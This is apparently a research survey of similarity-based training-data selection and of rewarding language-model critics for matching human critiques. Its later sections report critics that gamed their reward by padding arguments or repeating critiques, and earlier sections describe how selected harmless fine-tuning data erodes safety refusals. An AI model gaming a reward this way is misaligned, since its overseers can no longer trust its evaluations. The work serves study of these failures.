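Which texts count as duplicates also depends on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 documents with those of altered or translated versions. A gradient is the direction in which training on a text would move the model's parameters. In weaker models, gradients mostly followed surface features such as language and capitalisation. In more capable models, a document and its translation moved the parameters in similar directions, so training on both is partly redundant. A ROUGE-L filter would keep both, so it suits larger models less well. Kazdan and colleagues also found that close neighbours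 become unexpectedly common as a corpus grows, and that this happens in synthetic text at about a tenth of the corpus size needed in ordinary web text.

### Selecting examples that resemble a target

Other filters start from a small set of texts that represent what the model should be good at. An early method, DSIR, from *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023), compares word statistics. It counts the single words and adjacent pairs in each document and sorts the counts into 10,000 buckets with a hash function, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a bucket. In an example from *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025), "I love" and "love Montreal" land in the same one. Let pⱼ be the share of bucket j in the target set, qⱼ its share in the raw data and zⱼ its count in the document. The document's weight is then

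weight = product over all buckets of (pⱼ / qⱼ)^zⱼ

DSIR is more likely to select documents with high weights. Suppose "dosage" is ten times as common in the target set as in the raw data. If a document uses the word three times and everything else in it is equally common in both, its weight is 1,000, whether or not the dosage it gives is correct.

Matching word frequencies can nevertheless raise test scores. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ranked web documents in two corpora by how much each one brought its corpus's word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks. They trained models from scratch on the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents, or on all of them, using the same number of tokens each time. In one corpus, every stricter cut raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks, but accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such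 trend. The experiment tested pre-training rather than fine-tuning, but it shows that a filter can improve scores on the benchmarks it targets without improving the model generally.

For fine-tuning, developers usually look for the nearest neighbours of some tens or hundreds of target examples. They can measure closeness with embeddings or with gradients. The argument for gradients is that they estimate the effect of training. One small step on example z, with step size η, lowers the loss on a target example z′ by about

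η × ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. Two texts that look nothing alike can therefore count as close if training on one helps with the other. *LESS* (2024) turned this idea into a selection method, but computing the gradients took 48 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison that includes random baselines, in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They used several methods to select 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection and averaged its scores on seven tests. Random selection with equal shares from each source scored 47.5. Only two automatic methods beat it, and both chose examples with high cosine similarity to the target examples. One used an embedding model called GTR and scored 48.0. The other, RDS+, averaged the internal states of the language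 model itself and scored 50.9, compared with 49.5 for a human-curated mixture. A third cosine method, which used a newer embedding model, scored only 45.3, and methods that select texts by how predictable they are scored between 35.7 and 41.3. RDS+ was worth its extra computation only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more.

The choice of target examples can matter more than the selection method. Ivison and colleagues also used RDS+ to select 939,000 training examples for Llama 3.1 8B, once with target examples from all seven tests and once with target examples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts.

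| Selection | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Multilingual questions (TyDiQA) | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal shares | 72.4 | 87.4 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| RDS+, examples from all tests | 80.2 | 90.2 | 72.1 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, Arena Hard examples | 84.5 | 66.3 | 49.4 | 67.3 |

Selecting training data that resembled chat prompts gave the best chat score but made the model much worse at the other two tasks shown. With the older Llama 2 model and data pool, selecting for the same target did little harm, and the average score was 50.4.

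*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) used smaller experiments to test whether closeness to the target examples predicts usefulness. The researchers sorted a pool into ten groups by distance from the target examples and trained a model on 500 examples from each group. The loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance when distance was measured with gradients, but the relation was weak when it was measured with embeddings or internal states, and for some tasks the farthest group by these measures gave the lowest loss. Yet the group nearest by embedding scored higher than the group nearest by gradient on four of five tests, despite its higher loss, so low loss was also an imperfect proxy for usefulness. Targeted selection usually beat random choice for small training sets, but random choice often caught up as the sets grew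 towards 10,000 examples.

Selecting for breadth has done better in some recent work. *H-MSAE* (2026) chose 50,000 of 939,000 examples to cover many concepts, weighted by quality, and beat both random selection and training on the full set at three model sizes. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compressed the model's internal representations before selecting data, and beat full-data training by 0.6 to 0.7 points with at most 5% of the data.

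### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Ivison and colleagues did not analyse the safety of their models. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) showed that tests of ability can miss a serious side effect. The study fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model, on small subsets of public instruction data without overtly harmful content. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of 520 harmful requests. It complied with 13% on average after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples from the Alpaca dataset, and with 71% after fine-tuning on the same number of harmless examples that it represented as similar to harmful ones. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems, so the similarity may have had more to do with form than with subject.

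However, training examples that are far from harmful text can still be unsafe. With one version of the score, the examples farthest from the harmful ones did about as much damage as the nearest. The ranking became reliable only when the score also took safe answers into account.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained models on safety examples that were either the most or the least similar to the harmless data used for later fine-tuning. After that fine-tuning, the models with the most similar safety examples scored 3 to 7 percentage points higher on harmfulness than those with the least similar. The gap reached 10 points in one test that mixed extra safety examples into the later data. In one comparison, however, random safety examples did worse than the most similar ones. When the later data contained no extra safety examples,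 using all 7,700 examples in the safety training worked better than using any subset. The effect is therefore less clear than the one He and colleagues found.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even when the data isn't selected by similarity. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight newer models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. General instruction data usually had this effect, while medical questions never did and maths problems did in only one of the eight models. The finding by He and colleagues that random maths data was more damaging than random general instructions may therefore not hold for newer models.

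Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifier still worked on every fine-tuned version of the model when it used the states at the end of the request. The fine-tuned models' internal states still contained the information that a request was harmful, but the models refused less often.

Developers can use similar scores to protect a model. *DataShield* (2026) estimates how far each harmless example would shift a model towards compliance, so that developers can remove the riskiest. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes several other methods that score fine-tuning data for safety risk.

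### Removing examples by phrase

A phrase list is the crudest of these filters because it rejects any example that contains a listed string. Self-Instruct dropped instructions with words such as "image" or "graph" because GPT-3 could process only text. *SeRL* (2025), which also uses the 0.7 ROUGE-L threshold, has a similar list that includes "map" and "draw". A question about the chance that someone will "draw two red cards" would fail, although a text model can answer it.

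Developers also use phrase lists to delete refusals. He et al. removed answers with phrases such as "It is not appropriate" from their data before selecting examples. Such a list misses what *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) calls soft refusals, which offer advice or an alternative without declining outright. Deleting whole answers also deletes any reasons they give. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that, in a sample from a safety dataset, most answers with a refusal phrase went on to give a reason.

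The closest evidence on the possible effect of this deletion comes from Hsiung and colleagues, who added safety examples to the Alpaca data, at 3% of its size. For the model with the most safety training, this lowered the harmfulness score after fine-tuning from 32% to 22%. Removing a small number of refusals could plausibly raise the score by a comparable amount.

Phrase lists are also unreliable for measuring how harmful a fine-tuned model is. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 95% of the model's answers to harmful requests contained no listed refusal phrase, but a language model judge rated only 71% as fully harmful.

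### Why the effect is hard to see

A similarity filter produces no reward curve, so a team has to train a second model on an equally large random selection of the data and compare the two to find out what the filter changed.

Few teams start by comparing their selected data with a random set of the same size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that kept the 15,607 best-structured reasoning examples out of 62,562. Comparisons between earlier versions of the data had suggested that smaller, selected sets were better, and the researchers predicted a gain of more than 2 points over random choice. The selected set scored 69.5, a random set of the same size scored 69.0, and the full set also scored 69.5. In *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), random choice was consistently competitive with five methods that select by difficulty, and often beat them.

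One control run may not be enough, because results also vary by chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run three times with different random seeds, and compliance with harmful requests varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A researcher could therefore miss the effect of a filter that shifts refusals by a few points, or see an effect from a filter that has none.

The choice of test can also hide the damage. A team that used only the chat test would have seen the Arena Hard selection beat random selection by 12 points, but would have missed the 21-point drop in reading comprehension.

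## Does choosing the revision most similar to the critique pick the best revision?

One simple way to choose among revisions is to keep the one most similar to the critique. This rule compares a critique with an answer, whereas rewarding a critic for matching human critiques compares critiques with other critiques. Choosing revisions this way can only work if critiques resemble the answers they ask for.

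### The original experiment

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried the rule on summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarised 100 posts, and two of the researchers wrote critiques of the summaries. Given each post, summary and critique, InstructGPT then generated 20 refinements of up to 48 tokens. For each post, the researchers kept the refinement whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the critique's embedding, and they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected refinements.

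One published example fits the rule's rationale, that critiques often describe the ideal text. A woman feels uneasy about spending Mother's Day with her boyfriend's parents, and the critique asks the summary to mention that the couple "haven't talked about a future together yet". The refinement most similar to the critique contains those exact words. A randomly chosen one has the vaguer "haven't talked about their relationship yet" and adds advice that the critique didn't ask for. Similarity favours the better text here because the critique supplies a missing fact in words that belong in the summary. In another example, the critique asks the summary to mention that a couple have been together for seven months and that the man doesn't want sex, but the most similar of the 20 refinements mentions neither fact.

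A researcher compared the fine-tuned model's summaries of 100 new posts with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts, and preferred the model's 51.0 ± 5.0% of the time, where ± gives one standard error. The rate was 44.0 ± 5.0% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the initial summaries and 35.0 ± 4.8% for InstructGPT. The experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen refinements, so these figures don't show what the similarity rule contributed.

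The closest test compared the refinements themselves, before any fine-tuning. Two researchers who hadn't written the critiques ranked the refinements chosen for similarity to the critique above the initial summaries 67.0 ± 3.1% of the time, compared with 60.5 ± 3.0% for refinements picked at random from the same 20 and 50.3 ± 2.6% for refinements written without a critique. The chosen refinements also incorporated at least one point from the critique 72.0 ± 4.5% of the time, compared with 15.0 ± 3.6% for those written without a critique.

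Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model a critique. Choosing by similarity added 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 4.3 points if the two win rates are treated as independent. The true standard error may be smaller because both win rates come from the same posts, but a gain this large could easily be chance. Scheurer and colleagues relied on human raters because scores such as ROUGE agree poorly with people's preferences between summaries, yet they used another similarity score to choose the training data.

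### A direct test against random choice

In their 2023 follow-up, Scheurer and colleagues had 31 paid annotators write critiques and other annotations, and compared several rules for selecting a refinement. InstructGPT wrote five refinements of each summary, and each rule picked one. Human evaluators then ranked the picks, which gave each rule a win rate against random choice on a development set of 200 posts.

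| Selection rule | Win rate against random choice |
|---|---|
| Longest refinement | 65.0 ± 2.7% |
| OPT reward model, trained on 5,000 human comparisons | 63.3 ± 2.7% |
| GPT-3 reward model, trained on the same comparisons | 61.8 ± 2.9% |
| Language model asked whether the refinement incorporates the critique | 56.0 ± 3.0% |
| Embedding similarity to the critique | 48.3 ± 3.0% |

Embedding similarity did no better than chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 54%, so a small benefit or a small harm is still possible.

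The language model did somewhat better, but its success depended on how the question was worded. Scheurer and colleagues tried five wordings, which had individual win rates from 50.0% to 58.0%. In their main experiments, they selected refinements by averaging the model's answers across all five. On a separate set of 500 posts, the selected refinements addressed the critique's most important point 57.4 ± 2.2% of the time, compared with 49.6 ± 2.2% for random choice.

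The most successful rule chose the longest refinement, without using the critique. This probably worked because 77% of the critiques concerned missing information. The initial summaries averaged 29 tokens and the annotators' ideal summaries averaged 41, so a longer refinement had room for more of the important information, while the 48-token limit prevented rambling. Without such a limit, a model trained to maximise length could raise its score by padding.

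### Why the two studies differ

Scheurer and colleagues attribute the failure of embedding similarity to the variety of the new critiques, which were written by many annotators, whereas the researchers had written the old ones themselves. But variety alone can't be the cause. The rule ranks the refinements of one summary by their similarity to one critique, so the wording of other summaries' critiques doesn't affect the ranking. Having more writers can hurt only if more of their critiques are of a kind for which the rule fails.

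The instructions to the annotators suggest what that kind might be. In 2022, critiques had to say how to improve the summary. Three of the ten published examples are about 70 to 110 words long and spell out most of the missing content. In 2023, annotators could write in any form, but had to address only the most important shortcoming and be as brief as possible. Their critiques averaged 20 tokens. In a short critique, an annotator can say that something is missing without saying what, as in "This leaves out the most important part of the story". A refinement that adds the missing content needn't resemble such a critique, even though the critique is about coverage.

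The smaller number of candidates is another possible cause, though Scheurer and colleagues don't list it among the seven differences between the studies. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of five is 1.16 above it. If similarity tracked quality equally well in both studies, choosing from five refinements would give about 62% of the gain from choosing from 20, so having fewer candidates could shrink an advantage but not remove it.

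The results may also differ less than they seem. The 2022 advantage was uncertain, and the 2023 result doesn't rule out a small advantage. The studies used different raters, prompts and sampling settings.

The selection rule also cannot explain every difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. In 2022, fine-tuning on 100 refinements beat both InstructGPT and fine-tuning on the initial summaries. In 2023, when the language model chose the refinements, fine-tuning on 100 refinements only tied with fine-tuning on the initial summaries, and both did worse than InstructGPT. The win rate against human summaries fell to 19.6 ± 1.5%, partly because the new human summaries were much better. Evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time. With 5,000 refinements, the method's win rate was 31.3 ± 1.7%, higher than the 28.9 ± 1.7% from fine-tuning on the human summaries.

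The most plausible explanation for the selection result is that similarity helps when a critique contains the text that the revision should include, and fails when it doesn't. The researchers could check this with data they already have, because the annotators labelled each critique as concerning coverage, accuracy, coherence or something else. Neither paper reports the rule's win rate by type of critique.

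### When the critique names what should go

A critique that asks for a deletion usually has to name the thing to delete. Suppose a summary wrongly states that a woman's brother owes money, and the critique reads "remove the claim that her brother owes money". The model offers two refinements:

- P: "her brother owes money and she is upset"
- Q: "she is upset and plans to move out"

P repeats the false claim and Q removes it. A rule based on word overlap still keeps P, because P shares four of the critique's eight words ("her brother owes money") and Q shares none. With other critiques, the same rule can pick the better revision or pick arbitrarily.

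| Critique | Words shared with P | Words shared with Q | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove the claim that her brother owes money | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | P, which ignores the critique |
| mention that she plans to move out | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Q, which follows it |
| this is hard to follow | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Q, because it contains the word "to" |

The example shows how the rule can fail, but it doesn't test an embedding model, which might capture that "remove" reverses the request. The earlier tests of negations and swapped words give reason to doubt that a model would do so reliably, but they compared statements with other statements, not critiques with refinements.

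Real critiques do contain such requests. One from 2022 asks for several additions and the removal of the word "committed", which the chosen refinement leaves out. Both papers also include a preliminary test of whether models can delete particular insults from a sentence. One instruction was to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot" and change nothing else. An output that keeps "jerk" shares that word with the instruction, while the correct output shares none. The test used only one output per sentence, so it involved no selection. But the largest models produced exactly the right sentence less than 40% of the time, so a selection rule would have had many wrong outputs among its options.

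### Did the chosen refinements parrot the critiques?

Neither paper measured parroting. Both had people judge whether refinements incorporated the critique, but neither reported how much of the critique's wording the refinements repeated, or whether they repeated it without acting on the critique. Repeated wording alone doesn't show parroting, since in the Mother's Day example, using the critique's phrase was a sensible way to follow it.

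That example also shows a small sign of surface mimicry. The initial summary is written in the woman's own voice ("my boyfriend invited me"), but the critique calls her "the original poster". Both the chosen refinement and the randomly chosen one switch to "the original poster", while the refinement written without a critique keeps the first person. The model therefore took the phrase from the critique before any selection. Selecting by similarity could strengthen such habits, and fine-tuning could pass them on. The fine-tuned model sees only the post and its title, so it has no critique to repeat, but it could still learn to write in the style of one.

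An experiment could separate the effect of selection from the effect of reading the critique. For each summary, researchers would write two critiques, A and B, that make the same request in different words. The model would read only A and write 20 refinements. One copy of the pipeline would select the refinement most similar to A, and another would select the one most similar to B. If the refinements selected with A contained more of A's wording than those selected with B, the selection rule would be rewarding wording as well as content.

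Raters who didn't know how the refinements had been selected would then judge whether each one carried out the request. The researchers would compare how often the selected refinement parroted the critique under the similarity rule, random choice, random choice among refinements of similar length, and choice by a language model. The critiques would need to include requests for additions, requests for deletions and general complaints, because the similarity rule should fail most often on deletions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tells a model to make only the edits a critique calls for, and a similar instruction here would keep unrelated improvements from confounding the result.

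Finally, they would fine-tune one model on each set of selected refinements and count expressions typical of critiques in its summaries of new posts. The experiment would have to be larger than the one in 2022. It would need about 430 refinements per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in parroting from 5% to 10% of refinements.

### How later methods choose

Later work has mostly replaced similarity to the critique with a direct check of the refinement. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to computer programs and kept only refinements that passed automatic tests. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a code model to repair programs using human critiques. It wrote 30 refinements for each of 128 tasks that the original model had failed, and produced at least one working program for 61% of the tasks. The researchers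 picked one working program per task at random and fine-tuned the original model on these 78 examples. The fine-tuned model solved 36% of new tasks on the first try, compared with 22% after fine-tuning on the dataset's reference solutions and 33% after fine-tuning on repairs written by people.

As Chen and colleagues note, a program can pass the tests without following the critique. This matters less than following the critique but failing the tests, because the goal is a working program. Text overlap still affected the repair model's training data. Chen and colleagues discarded any human repair whose edit distance from the faulty program (the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced) was at least half the length of the longer of the two programs. This filter favored repairs similar to the original, which suited their aim of making small repairs but would exclude a correct program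 written from scratch.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, used a reward model to choose among as many as 16 refinements of open-ended answers. Increasing the number of refinements from two to 16 raised the score on the Arena Hard chat test from 88.4 to 89.6, a gain within the margin of error. Their work also shows that copying can arise without any similarity score. After supervised fine-tuning on human edits, their editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique contained clear suggestions for improvement. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to copy because human editors keep most of the original words, so copying the answer predicts most of the edited text correctly. They trained another reward model to score good edits above unchanged copies and edits that did not address the critique. After reinforcement learning with this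 reward, the plain copying stopped.

*HelpSteer3* also used a word count to choose critiques. Many generated critiques described an answer without suggesting improvements, so the pipeline ranked critiques by how many words such as "however", "improve" and "lack" they contained. Wang and colleagues later fine-tuned other models on the pipeline's final answers, so the word count indirectly served as a reward. One of those models, Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. The data was therefore still useful for training, but no comparison isolates the rule's effect.

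Some methods don't choose among refinements. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) pairs each refinement with the original answer to create preference data for training. This relies on good critiques. Across five combinations of text, images, audio and video, the self-improving models beat the initial models in 57% to 67% of comparisons when a trained model supplied the critiques, but only 33% to 48% without that model. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) instead trains a model to identify desirable behaviour, which the policy then imitates.

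Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also learn from the refinements that fail. They give each refinement a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the policy's first attempts at the same prompt. If a quarter of the first attempts are correct, a correct refinement gets +0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25. Training then makes the policy more likely to give the correct refinement as its first answer, without seeing the critique, and less likely to give the incorrect one. On a set of logic puzzles, this method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 37% for GRPO without critiques. Imitating only the correct refinements, which Song and colleagues treat as the approach of the 2023 follow-up, did worse on the puzzles and on a maths test.

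## What does a critic learn when it is rewarded for matching human critiques?

A team that trains a critic can score its comments against a person's comments on the same answers. This compares two texts of the same kind, unlike choosing revisions by their similarity to a critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* applies this idea to critics that act as judges. Such a critic, called a generative reward model, reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique comparing them and gives a verdict on which is better. Developers can then use its verdicts to reward other models.

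The critic can only learn, over many scores, what kinds of comment tend to match human critiques. It can't copy the human critique, which is never part of its input.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers usually train these critics by rewarding verdicts that agree with a human label. But a guess between two answers is right half the time. Suppose a critic finds the deciding difference in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest. It is right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound judgement, so training reinforces whatever critique came with it.

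In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user wants adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human annotator preferred the second of two answers, mainly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second answer, but it praised the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters", and gave none of the annotator's four reasons. The stronger model o3 made the same choice and gave three of the four reasons.

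*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* estimates that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34%) and a small specialist critic (44%) were above that range. This was very uncommon on maths problems, where a guess is rarely right. But the study counted a critique as flawed when it didn't match the human critique closely enough. A sound objection that the annotator didn't mention would count as a flaw, so the percentages may be too high.

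### A reward that counts arguments

The study's method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus when the critic gives the same reasons as the annotator. A separate language model, GPT-5 mini, reads both critiques and works out the score:

1. It counts the annotator's core arguments, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the verdict on their own. If the annotator names a fatal error, only that error counts.
2. It counts the critic's core arguments.
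3. It looks for matches. Two arguments match if they make the same point, for or against the same answer. Each of the critic's arguments can match only once.
4. It computes precision (the share of the critic's arguments that match), recall (the share of the annotator's arguments that the critic found) and, from these, F1:

F1 = 2 × matches / (annotator's arguments + critic's arguments)

This is the formula for ROUGE-L F1 with arguments in place of words. The critic's total reward is −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict, and 1 + λ for a right verdict with an F1 above 0.5, where λ is at most 1.

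The threshold allows few extra arguments. If the annotator names one fatal error, a critic that names it and adds one other argument has an F1 of 0.67 and gets the bonus. If the critic adds two other arguments, its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus.

Matching arguments avoids some of the errors of word overlap. Suppose the annotator writes "Response A gives the wrong dose". The sentence "Response B gives the wrong dose" has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.83 against it, although it criticizes the other response. "A tells the patient to take twice the safe amount" makes the annotator's point but scores only 0.25. Under the matching rule, only this paraphrase should count as a match. A cosine between embeddings would probably handle the paraphrase better than ROUGE-L, but it would still have trouble with the swap of A for B.

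To choose this score, the researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or flawed and checked how often each method agreed with the labels.

| Scoring model | Judges the critique directly | F1 on all arguments | F1 on core arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.735 | 0.857 | 0.918 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.490 | 0.776 | 0.857 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.265 | 0.755 | 0.735 |

Matching did far better than direct judgement, but the matching methods were also given the human critique, which works as an answer key. The model that judged directly was given only the prompt, the answers and the critique it was judging. A fairer test would give it the human critique too. The sample is also small. GPT-5 mini was right on 42 of 49 critiques, or 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 93%.

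### Does matching make a better judge?

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set came with a human critique. For the rest, RM-NLHF trains a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the critic's text. In a smaller test, giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than giving no bonus at all. MetaRM also had to keep training alongside the critic, because a frozen version became less accurate as the critic's writing changed.

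The 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF critic averaged 63.4% on seven tests of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 61.6% for a critic trained on the same data with labels alone. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The gap was wider when each critic served as the reward for training another model. Four judge models preferred the answers of the model trained with RM-NLHF in 52% of comparisons, and those of the model trained with the labels-only critic in 39%.

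The wording of the critiques also changed. Across one validation set, the RM-NLHF critic used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while the critic trained only on labels used 1,633. Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less common. The larger vocabulary shows that the critic wasn't just repeating stock phrases, but it doesn't show whether the critic found more faults or only picked up the annotators' harsher tone. A more informative test had an editing model revise programs using the critiques. The revised programs passed their tests on 87.2% of problems with RM-NLHF and 82.3% with the label-only critic, a difference of eight of the benchmark's 164 problems.

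Wang and colleagues found larger gains with a stricter form of matching. They split each human critique into concrete reasons and drop generic remarks. The critic lists its own reasons in order of importance, and a language model pairs them one to one with the human reasons, so that a single broad reason can't match several specific ones. The reward is the quality of the matched list if the critic's verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong. A 14-billion-parameter critic averaged 82.9% over two benchmarks with this reward, compared with 76.8% with labels alone.

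Their results also show that training on labels alone made the critic worse at recovering the annotators' reasons. The share it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, whereas training on both labels and reasons raised it to 37%. Comments that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under label-only training, and almost vanished when the reward included reasons. The improvement carried over only partly to creative writing, where a different group of annotators had supplied the reasons. There, training on both signals raised the share of recovered reasons from 24% to 25%, while label-only training cut it to 17%.

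A later comparison, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It trained critics with several methods on the same two base models, using 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques.

| Training signal | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

RM-NLHF did 0.3 points better than labels on one model and 0.2 points worse on the other. Wang and colleagues' method did slightly worse than labels on both, but it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Li and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method and trained only small add-on layers, so their result doesn't refute the earlier gains, but it does suggest that those gains depend on the set-up.

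EnGRICH uses the human critiques differently. A language model turns each one into a checklist of points that a good critique of that pair should cover, and a second model learns to write such checklists for pairs without a human critique. A verifier then marks each point as matched (m), missing (u) or incorrect (e), and the critic's score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect point therefore lowers the score more than a missing one. When every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong, the critic is also shown the checklist and its marks and tries again. Without the score, the 12-billion-parameter critic's average fell from 70.3 to 68.2, and the share of its correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. The second figure again measures agreement with human critiques, so it partly tests the critic on what the reward trained it to do.

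### How the critics gamed the score

An appendix to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes two kinds of reward hacking. The first appeared when the reward was recall. The critic learned to produce too many arguments, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell.

For example, suppose the annotator gives three core arguments. One critic produces three arguments, two of which match the annotator's. Another produces as many as it can, twelve in all, and these include all three of the annotator's.

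| Critic | Arguments | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Padded | 12 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Recall divides by the number of the annotator's arguments, which the critic can't change, so adding an argument can raise recall but never lower it. F1 also divides by the critic's own total, so the padded critique falls below the 0.5 threshold and loses its bonus.

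The second kind of hacking appeared under F1 after long training. Responses grew very long, the bonus for matching rose implausibly and the verdicts got worse. The critic had learned to repeat the same critique. The formula shouldn't reward this, because repeating an argument adds no new match, but the model doing the counting probably made mistakes. If the annotator gives three arguments and the critic gives only one of them, F1 is 2/4, or 0.5, and there is no bonus. If the critic states it twice and the scorer mistakenly counts two arguments and two matches, F1 becomes 4/5. MetaRM may have made similar errors, since the long runs used it too.

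The revised scoring prompt tells the scorer to check first for repeated points and give a score of zero if it finds any. This removes the reward for plain repetition. A critic that restated one point in different words could still avoid the zero if the scorer failed to recognise the paraphrase, and MetaRM learns the new rule only indirectly, from the scores.

Withholding the bonus from wrong verdicts is another safeguard. When the researchers removed this condition, the average fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the match with human critiques stalled or declined late in training. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons but not verdicts, their critic began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

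A bonus limited to correct verdicts can still dominate training. If all eight sampled verdicts on a pair are correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small bonus weight λ then produces the same advantages as a large one. Li and colleagues leave out that division.

Neither of the newer scores fully removes the incentive to pad. Wang and colleagues use average precision, which adds up the precision at each matching reason and divides by the number of human reasons. If there are three human reasons and the critic's first two reasons match, the score is (1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding ten more reasons, of which only the last matches, raises it to 0.75. Reasons added at the end never lower the score, though any gain is small. Keypoint-F1 ignores anything that isn't on the checklist, so irrelevant additions don't lower the score. EnGRICH's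 critiques stayed about as long as those of the other trained critics, but each run made only one pass over the data, and RM-NLHF's repetition appeared only after longer training.

### Human critics as a target

A critic trained to match human critiques also learns the habits of the people who wrote them. For example, some systems that review scientific papers learn simply by imitating human reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, lists OpenReviewer, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Supervised fine-tuning of this kind rewards the model for reproducing the exact words of the human review, and therefore for leaving out whatever the reviewer left out.

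Other papers use reinforcement learning with a reward for several qualities of a review. *REMOR* (2025) used GRPO with such a reward and found that people did not favour criticism when choosing between reviews, even though reviewing guidelines encourage it. They cared more about whether a review discussed a paper's importance and suggested solutions. A reward fitted to those preferences could produce a milder reviewer that finds fewer faults. *REM-CTX* (2026) also rewards the use of material outside the main text, such as a paper's figures and related knowledge, which a reviewer's comments may never mention.

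### Rewarding what a critique achieves

A critic can also be rewarded for the revision its critique leads to. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a small critic to comment on GPT-3's outputs. GPT-3 revised each output, and the critic's reward was the average of three ROUGE scores between the revision and a reference. The reward still depended on text overlap, but the critic could word its comments in any way that improved the revision's score.

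One task, putting lists of words in alphabetical order, shows the difference from imitation, because the critic's reward was based on the number of word edits between GPT-3's revision and the correct list.

| Source of the critique | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-3's first attempt) | 63.7% |
| Critic that imitates example critiques | 38.9% |
| Same critic, then rewarded for the revision | 66.1% |
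| Fixed instruction, "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| Correct critiques | 75.9% |

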